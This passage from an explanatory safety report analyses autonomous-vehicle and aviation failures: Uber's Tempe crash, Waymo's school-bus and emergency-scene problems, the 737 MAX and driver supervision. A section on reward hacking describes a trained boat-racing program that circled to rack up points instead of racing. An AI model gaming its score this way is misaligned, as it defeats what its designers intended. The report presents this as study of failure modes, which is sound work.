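Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency, so most of the benefit probably came from braking promptly and hard. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either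 avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The two results agree, although on the five grades of evidence Volvo's simulation counts as argument and Thatcham's trial as a test.

By December 2018, Uber had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. These changes removed a real technical conflict and took the companies only nine months.

### The operator and the probable cause

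The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up one second before it, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

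The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash, though even an attentive operator might not have noticed her at first because the car was still coming out of a bend. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely watched video from the driver-facing camera.

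The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against their growing complacency
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

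The NTSB lists the software's misreading among its findings, as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and managed, but does not name it as a cause in its own right. That makes sense for a test car, since everyone expected its software to make mistakes and the operator was there to catch them. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the same misreading would be a much more important part of the explanation.

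Uber left jaywalking out of its software even though it knew about the hazard. Its training course for operators included motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company had also switched off the factory braking without fully replacing its functions, which is one of the four signs of careless deployment.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed and could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That result comes only from simulation, whereas the misreading happened on the road and investigators traced it through the logs almost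 moment by moment.

### Recent cases with less certain causes

Avride, which develops automated vehicles, began offering rides to the public in Dallas in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars in Dallas and Austin. An operator was in the driver's seat each time, and the crashes led to one alleged minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped vehicles and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

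Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company gives the cause as software that may "execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This describes the behaviour but doesn't really explain it. The software may have failed to detect the car in the next lane, predicted that it would give way, or left too small a gap. NHTSA suspects "inappropriate assertiveness", which would fit the last two explanations better than the first. One of Avride's fixes prevents a lane change when the software identifies a potential conflict, which can help only if the software has detected the other car. The crashes were observed in operation, but misperception may not be the main cause.

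The recall covers sideways manoeuvres but not the collisions with stationary objects. Avride refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA counted 16 crashes. The company finished installing the main fixes on 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. A further update, still in progress at the time of the recall, warns the operator of a possible collision.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) covers 24,214 Rivian cars whose hands-free motorway software might incorrectly identify other vehicles. That software assists a driver but does not replace one. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, issued a recall in June after several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A car might do this because it fails to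 detect a barrier, or because it detects the barrier but does not treat the ramp as closed.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what NHTSA called "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), they had also failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

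Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a limitation that can make a system unsafe without any malfunction. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", as quoted in The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. He wanted solutions from developers by the end of July. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the target.

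Misperception probably explains only some of these incidents. A car that drives past flares towards a fire may not have recognised them, but a car that blocks an ambulance may have recognised it and then chosen a bad place to stop. The first car would need better perception, and the second would need better rules about where to go. Without an investigation that separates the two causes, the incidents count as observed in operation.

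### A crash that a careful driver might also have had

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, relies on video from the school and the car. Five cars were waiting at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large Chevrolet in front. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 miles (27 kilometres) an hour where the limit was 25, braked but still hit her.

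Nothing in this account shows that the car misread what its sensors could detect. A human driver couldn't see a child behind a large vehicle either. A careful driver at that speed who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, and so would also hit a child who appears 8 metres ahead. At 10 miles an hour, the same driver would need only about 6 metres and would stop in time.

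The outcome may therefore have depended on the car's speed before the girl came into view. NHTSA asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. A careful driver might have gone slower than 17 miles an hour. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account. The two agencies also differ on basic facts. NHTSA's earlier document says the child ran from behind a double-parked vehicle, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign.

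The Tempe crash is different because the NTSB found that an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg for several seconds. Comparing the machine with a careful human can thus separate cases in which the machine lost information from those in which nobody had it, but it cannot settle whether the machine should have been more cautious than most people are.

### Altered road signs

The errors in these cases were accidental, but researchers have shown that people can also cause such errors deliberately, most famously with road signs. They adjust a pattern of stickers or paint until an image classifier scores a wrong label higher than the right one, then put the pattern on a sign. The classifier may then report a speed limit where a person sees a stop sign with some graffiti on it. This has worked with physical signs as well as digital images, although the effect can depend on the distance, the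 viewing angle and the classifier.

The experiments show that a classifier can mislabel a sign that people read easily, but not that an altered sign will cause a crash. For that to happen, the wrong label would have to persist as the car approached, and the rest of the system would have to act on it. Many cars have other information to draw on. Uber's test cars, for instance, used detailed maps that included the traffic signals and signs along their routes. Even a car that ran a stop sign would hit something only if another road user was in the way.

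None of the investigations and recalls described above involved an altered sign, and no public investigation appears to have traced a real crash to one. The case that altered signs could cause crashes therefore rests on argument rather than documented crashes. The evidence is much stronger for the danger of systems misreading ordinary pedestrians, roadworks and emergency scenes, which developers would neglect if they prepared only for malicious stickers.

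### Listing what can cause a misreading

ISO 21448 requires developers to identify "triggering conditions". *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes each as a specific set of physical properties and environmental states in which the system performs worse than it should. For Uber's car, one might have been a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. Engineers would have recorded the resulting fault alongside it: when the pedestrian's label changes, the software drops the motion history. They could have fixed the loss of motion history without first improving the classifier.

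The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Verification focuses on the known unsafe scenarios, and validation looks for unsafe ones that engineers don't yet know about. Jaywalking was clearly a known unsafe scenario in 2018.

To find such conditions systematically, Molloy and McDermid adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a chemical-industry method that relies on guide words like those in the depot analysis. Analysts using their York method start from hazards that engineers have already identified for the whole vehicle and look for causes in the sensors, the machine learning and the environment.

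Molloy and McDermid also describe three simple prompts for the vehicle as a whole: omission, commission and incorrect. Applied to the detection of a pedestrian, they give:

- **Omission.** The software reports nobody when someone is there, and the car keeps going.
- **Commission.** The software reports a person on an empty road, and the car brakes for no reason.
- **Incorrect.** The software reports a bicycle instead of a pedestrian, and predicts the wrong path.

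Each answer can lead to a safety requirement, such as a limit on how often false detections may occur. These requirements often conflict, because a more sensitive detector misses fewer people but raises more false alarms. Uber's one-second pause guarded against false alarms, but it left the car with almost no defence once a real pedestrian was in its path. An analyst would also have had to consider how errors develop over time, since in Tempe the repeated switching between labels did more damage than a single wrong label.

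### Scenario tests and the limits of any list

Once engineers have a list, they can test the system against it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail for test scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a walking speed between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value, so engineers can run it. Volvo's 20 variations of Herzberg's walk were concrete scenarios, each with its own walking speed and crossing angle.

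Twenty simulation runs cover very few of the possible scenarios. A scenario with only ten features, each with ten possible values, has ten billion combinations. At one second per simulation, running them all would take more than 300 years. Engineers cannot rely on testing the features one at a time either, because they interact. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is dangerous only when other obstacles are in particular places. Random sampling covers more combinations than hand-written lists, but most of the combinations it tests are uneventful.

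Hodge and colleagues propose having one language model write scenarios and a second criticise them. A simulator runs the scenarios, and the program then either varies the revealing ones or tries something new. In simulation, this method found more edge cases than baseline techniques. Even crude simulations can expose errors in a robot's navigation software.

More computing power would not make a list of test scenarios complete, because the scenarios are sampled from a description of the operating conditions, and that description may leave out something nobody thought to include. The world also changes after the engineers finish the list, and an overnight software update can change how the car responds to a scenario it passed the day before.

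### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A self-driving car needs a way to detect situations its designers did not cover. One obvious signal is its classifier's confidence, such as "93 percent certain that this is a pedestrian". Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures usually lack a sound statistical basis, and that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in their training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the designers covered the situation, though a low score can be a useful warning.

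Uncertainty in a model's output can come from three sources: how well the model fits, how good the input data is, and whether the situation lies within the model's intended scope. Without relying on the classifier, software can measure whether an image is too dark or blurred and compare the weather and location with the intended operating conditions. A poor fit is harder to catch, because a clear picture of a familiar street may give no sign that the label is wrong.

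Inconsistent labels can also indicate that a system is misreading its surroundings. In Tempe, the label switched several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A monitor that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing could have acted without identifying the object. The NTSB did not test this idea, and such a monitor would presumably sometimes slow the car for a shadow or a plastic bag.

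Such false alarms are less dangerous at low speed. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. It reported no increase in false alarms there after removing the one-second pause. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and 29 metres from 45. A lower speed limit makes the service less useful but leaves more time to correct a misreading, including one that nobody anticipated.

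## Rules and commands that are unsafe as designed

A driverless car can detect and correctly label everything around it and still drive dangerously because its designers gave it a bad rule. The depot vans' three-second rule, for example, let a van drive well beyond the range of its sensors before stopping.

Sometimes two sensible rules conflict in a particular situation, and the system prioritizes the wrong one. Other designs are safe only if people behave in a particular way, such as reacting within four seconds, and they don't. Waymo's robotaxis appear to have had both problems around school buses. In the Boeing 737 MAX, a false assumption about pilots contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

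### Making way for a stopped bus

When children get on or off an American school bus, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

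Waymo's first explanation concerned what the car could detect. The company said that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In December, Waymo filed a recall that gave a different reason for a wider pattern of such incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account, which runs as follows:

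1. A Waymo car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The software concludes that the car may be blocking the bus or another "priority vehicle".
3. A feature meant to keep the car out of such vehicles' way takes priority over waiting.
4. The car drives on while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

The feature makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out. It predates the software release of 20 August 2025, and Waymo traced no such incidents to it before then. That release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions made it more likely to classify itself as being in the way. A rule that had been harmless became dangerous because another part of the software changed.

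Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the conflict had an obvious answer. He writes that a school bus doesn't move until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals, so a waiting car has no reason to clear its path.

Koopman also doubts that the conflict explains every incident. He writes that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping. Even the Atlanta case is uncertain. It happened on the same day as the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault, but the recall report names no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour, while NHTSA describes one that stopped. Waymo's engineers had access to the logs and Koopman did not, so the priority conflict is probably real,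 but it is much less clear how many of the incidents it caused.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November 2025 and finished on 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and said that no collisions had occurred.

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The car was travelling in the opposite direction to the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active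 signals?"

An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo then drove past a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo, and there was no crash.

The priority rule may have played no part here. The car was right to wait and would have been safe if it had stayed where it was. The procedure was safe only if the assistant, more than a thousand miles away, answered correctly, because one wrong answer could set the car moving. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause by March 2026, and its preliminary account does not explain the assistant's mistake. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have misjudged it.

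### Did the fix work?

On 5 November 2025, the day the installation began, Waymo assured the Austin school district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

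The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Four days later, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to the recall but not the pause. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

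Some of the five later violations may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But that cannot explain why the district's count, as Koopman quotes it, had reached 24 by January. Five more violations in about eight weeks is slower than the 1.5 a week the district reported in November, but schools were on holiday for part of that period.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had stopped their school-bus safety violations. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements around school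 buses and had received no citations since March. It adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. No collision has been reported in these cases.

Most of the violations could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it may be as long as a year. NHTSA's statement does establish that the violations continued. The query should show whether they continued for the same reason.

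Waymo's reply has gaps too. A violation leads to a citation only if someone catches the car, and fewer school buses run when schools close for the summer. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, but reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Koopman estimates that the 24 violations in Austin came from a fleet of about 200 cars, a rate of 12 percent, compared with roughly 1 percent of human drivers. The comparison is rough because a robotaxi drives for most of the day and meets far more buses than a family car does. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

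### When "proceed" is an unsafe command

STPA, the method that treats safety as a matter of control, suits this case because the sensors and brakes could all have worked. The loss to prevent is an injury to a child. The hazard is a car moving past a school bus while children may be crossing. Two controllers can set the car moving, the driving software and the remote assistant, and the command to examine is "proceed". Each of the method's four types of unsafe command gives an example:

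| Type | Example with a school bus |
|---|---|
| Given when it is unsafe | The software sends the car past the bus while the stop arm is out |
| Not given when it is needed | The arm is in and the road is clear, but the car stays put with an ambulance behind it |
| Given too early | The arm starts to fold in while a child is still in the road, and the car moves off |
| Applied too long | The arm swings out when the car is already approaching, and the car keeps going |

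NHTSA divided the problem in a similar way in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking about cars that pass a bus while it is preparing to load, loading or finishing, or whenever the stop arm is out.

The next step is to ask how the first command in the table could come about. The priority feature could outweigh the order to wait. The signals could be hidden from the car's sensors, as Waymo said of Atlanta. The classifier could mistake the flashing lights for something else. Or a remote assistant could give the wrong answer. A requirement that covers all four might read:

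*A car that detects a stopped school bus stops, and stays stopped until its own sensors confirm that the red lights are off, the stop arm is in and nobody is crossing. No prediction, priority rule or remote answer can override this. The car may move earlier only if the bus driver or a police officer directs it to.*

Waymo describes its remedy more narrowly, saying the software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above waiting for a school bus. The recall report does not specify the update's "other enhancements" around school buses. The new ranking prevents one of the four ways the car could end up passing a bus, and on 12 January the car passed the bus in another.

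Hindsight makes this analysis look easier than it was, but the first row of the table requires only knowledge of traffic law. By 3 December, 40 days before the Austin error, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria its software or remote assistance could use to decide to pass a stopped bus.

If a bus breaks down with its stop arm out, a car that obeys the requirement will wait behind it until somebody comes, and may block an ambulance. Engineers could allow an exception when two remote assistants independently confirm that the bus is empty, but they would then have to analyse that exception in the same way.

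A priority conflict like the one with school buses may also help explain why Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" as part of the cause. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. From outside, that failure looks much like the school-bus fault, though the cause may be different.

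### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose more prone to rise in some manoeuvres. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large. MCAS took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

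On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used the switches on his control column to bring it back up. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly, and 157 people died.

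MCAS worked to its specification on both flights. Each command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, but nothing limited the total from repeated commands. An earlier version acted only if a high angle of attack and a high g-force occurred together, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight.

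Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and counter any unwanted movement by MCAS within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic.

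The assumption about pilots also determined how Boeing classified the hazard. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS command in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The certification rules allow a major failure condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic one. The lower rating therefore allowed Boeing to make MCAS depend on one sensor, which a catastrophic rating would have ruled out.

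In 2019 the NTSB found that in the simulator tests behind the rating, Boeing had made the tail move without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In the air, the same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, and alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings. The pilots of the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights therefore had to deal with several problems at once, close to the ground, when the test pilots had dealt with only one.

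Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. They also found that relying on one sensor met all the certification requirements. The fault therefore lay partly in the guidelines, so checking the design against them more carefully would not have revealed it.

Some pilots responded as Boeing expected. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded all 737 MAX pilots of this procedure. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but at their high speed they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

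The NTSB later argued that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed. That criticism may be fair, but it does little to defend the design, because both the original safety assessment and the first remedy after Lion Air depended on pilots performing a difficult procedure correctly under extreme pressure. This hazard has occurred in operation, and the sequence of events from the sensor to the crash is well documented.

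### Reward hacking

Boeing's engineers specified what MCAS should do, but in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, engineers specify a score and the system learns by trial and error whatever behaviour raises it. If the score does not fully capture what the engineers want, the system may earn a high score in ways they never intended, which is called reward hacking.

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how OpenAI trained a program to play it. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the program to maximize those points. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat around it in circles. The boat caught fire, crashed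 into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat takes three minutes to reach the finish and collects 1,000 points on the way, while a circle through the lagoon takes ten seconds and earns 100. In three minutes, a circling boat completes 18 circles and earns 1,800 points. A program that maximises points should therefore circle, and more training would only make it better at circling.

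Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a precise form. Let J(π) be the average score that a behaviour π earns under the engineers' scoring rule, and T(π) its average value under what they really want. The scoring rule is hackable if there are two possible behaviours, π and π′, for which

J(π′) > J(π) but T(π′) < T(π).

A score is hackable if a change of behaviour can raise it while making the real result worse. When a system can adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, almost every imperfect score is provably hackable. The exceptions are trivial, such as a score that is the same whatever the system does. Engineers can avoid this problem by restricting what the system can do. For example, if the boat could not turn back, it could score in the lagoon on only one pass.

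The result shows that a bad change exists, not that training will find it, and many imperfect scores work well enough in practice. The boat demonstrates the mechanism in a test where nothing real could get hurt. Waymo's school-bus fault should not be counted as another instance, because the recall report describes a conflict of priorities and does not mention a learned score. Koopman speculates that the fault may stem from a move towards end-to-end machine learning, in which one learned model handles everything from sensing to steering, but no investigation has confirmed this. In both cases, though, designers specified a reasonable stand-in for what they wanted, using points to represent progress or moving aside to represent courtesy, and it failed to match their real aim in a situation they had not considered.

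### Finding a wrong requirement

Verification compares a system with its requirements, so it cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. Suppose a specification requires a car to move if it is blocking a priority vehicle. A tester puts the car in front of a school bus with its stop arm out, the software classifies the car as blocking the bus, and the car drives on. The car passes the test because it met the requirement, even though driving on was dangerous. More passes would make the engineers more confident that the car will do this every time.

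Engineers therefore have to validate the requirements against something outside the specification, such as traffic law, accident records, or the experience of school bus drivers. They also have to check the requirements against one another. A system with 200 requirements has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, too many to discuss one by one. Engineers can start with the pairs that can give opposite commands to the same part, such as "stay" and "move" for a car's wheels. They have to repeat the search after each significant change, since Waymo's two rules coexisted without known trouble until an update to the prediction software.

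Independent sensors help when the danger comes from a false reading. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than a few degrees. The software cannot identify the faulty sensor from two readings, but it does not need to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. In Austin, the car could likewise have treated the assistant's "No" as a disagreement and kept waiting if its own software had found flashing lights likely. More sensors would not, however, help a car that detects the bus correctly but ranks its rules in the wrong order.

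Designers can limit what any one function may do. The redesigned MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling on the control column. Likewise, a feature that moves a car aside to make way could be limited to a few metres and never allowed to pass a school bus's stop arm. Such limits work even when nobody has foreseen why the function might go wrong, which makes them especially useful for learned systems. However, a limit that is too tight disables the function in the rare case that needs it.

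Waymo's recall report states that the update went out after "successful validation", but testing whether the old fault is gone is narrower than testing whether the car now waits for school buses. Koopman asks how anyone outside the company can know that a fix works, and suggests removing stopped school buses from the operating conditions until Waymo can show that its cars handle them. The company could route cars away from bus stops at the scheduled times or put human drivers back in the cars. With the pause that Austin's schools asked for, Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service a day.

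A convincing test would recreate the conditions that could cause the hazard. It would put the car in a side street where it cannot see the school bus's lights, have a child still crossing as the stop arm folds in, and have the remote assistant give the wrong answer.

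## Human supervisors who notice or act too late

Many autonomous systems rely on a person to step in when the machine makes a mistake. The operator of Uber's test car failed to do so because she was looking at her phone. Such operators are sometimes careless, but even people who try hard are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Engineers have had good reason to know this since the 1980s.

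### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, that often means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

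Supervisors' attention fails first. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The experiments she relied on, by Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, support the milder claim that attention declines but doesn't disappear. Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that, a rate that would make a supervisor a poor safeguard.

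A long run of good performance makes this worse, because operators come to trust the system and see little reason to keep watching it. Some managers made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

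Operators who only monitor a process also gradually lose the skill to control it by hand. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. The operator then has to take over just when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

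The last problem is that supervisors need time to understand what a process is doing before they take it over. Operators who ran plants manually used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over suddenly has had no chance to do this. The automatic system may also have hidden the trouble by compensating for it until it no longer could.

### How long a takeover takes

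Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control of a car driving itself at 70 miles (113 kilometres) an hour. The car occasionally asked each driver to take over, both when the driver was reading and when they had nothing else to do. The median time was about 4.6 seconds without reading and 6.1 seconds with it. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds.

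A car at 70 miles an hour covers 31.3 metres every second, so it travels about 156 metres during a five-second takeover. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 70 metres to stop. The takeover request would have to come at least 226 metres before the obstacle. The sensors on Uber's car first detected Elaine Herzberg from less than half that distance.

The drivers in this study faced no emergency, so they could take their time. A real threat would probably have hurried them. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers who were busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. Also, a hand on the wheel shows that the driver has resumed control, but not that the driver understands the traffic.

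### Tesla's Autopilot

Takeover times matter most for cars that let the driver look away until alerted to take over. Tesla's Autopilot, however, is a driver-assistance system. It steers within a lane and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to act at any moment. No one aboard a robotaxi has that duty, so inattention among Tesla drivers is weak evidence of how well driverless cars drive.

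NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators set many aside, for example because another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

The investigators then asked how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. They had enough data to answer for 109 frontal crashes:

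| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these incidents, then, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents where the data showed how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their engagement, so a driver could pass the checks without watching the road.

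NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting the driver's hand on the wheel and then switching its steering off, which may have discouraged people from taking part in the driving. In the rival systems it tested, lane-keeping resumed by itself after the driver adjusted the wheel. In 55 crashes in the detailed analysis, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds.

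This evidence shows that drivers supervising Autopilot sometimes notice hazards or act too late, but it does not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Investigators who study only crashes cannot count the hazards that drivers caught in time. Tesla's data is also incomplete, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags fire in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes.

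Not every Tesla crash is a failure of supervision. Investigators of a 2026 crash that killed a woman in her home found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). A better check on the driver's attention might not have prevented it.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

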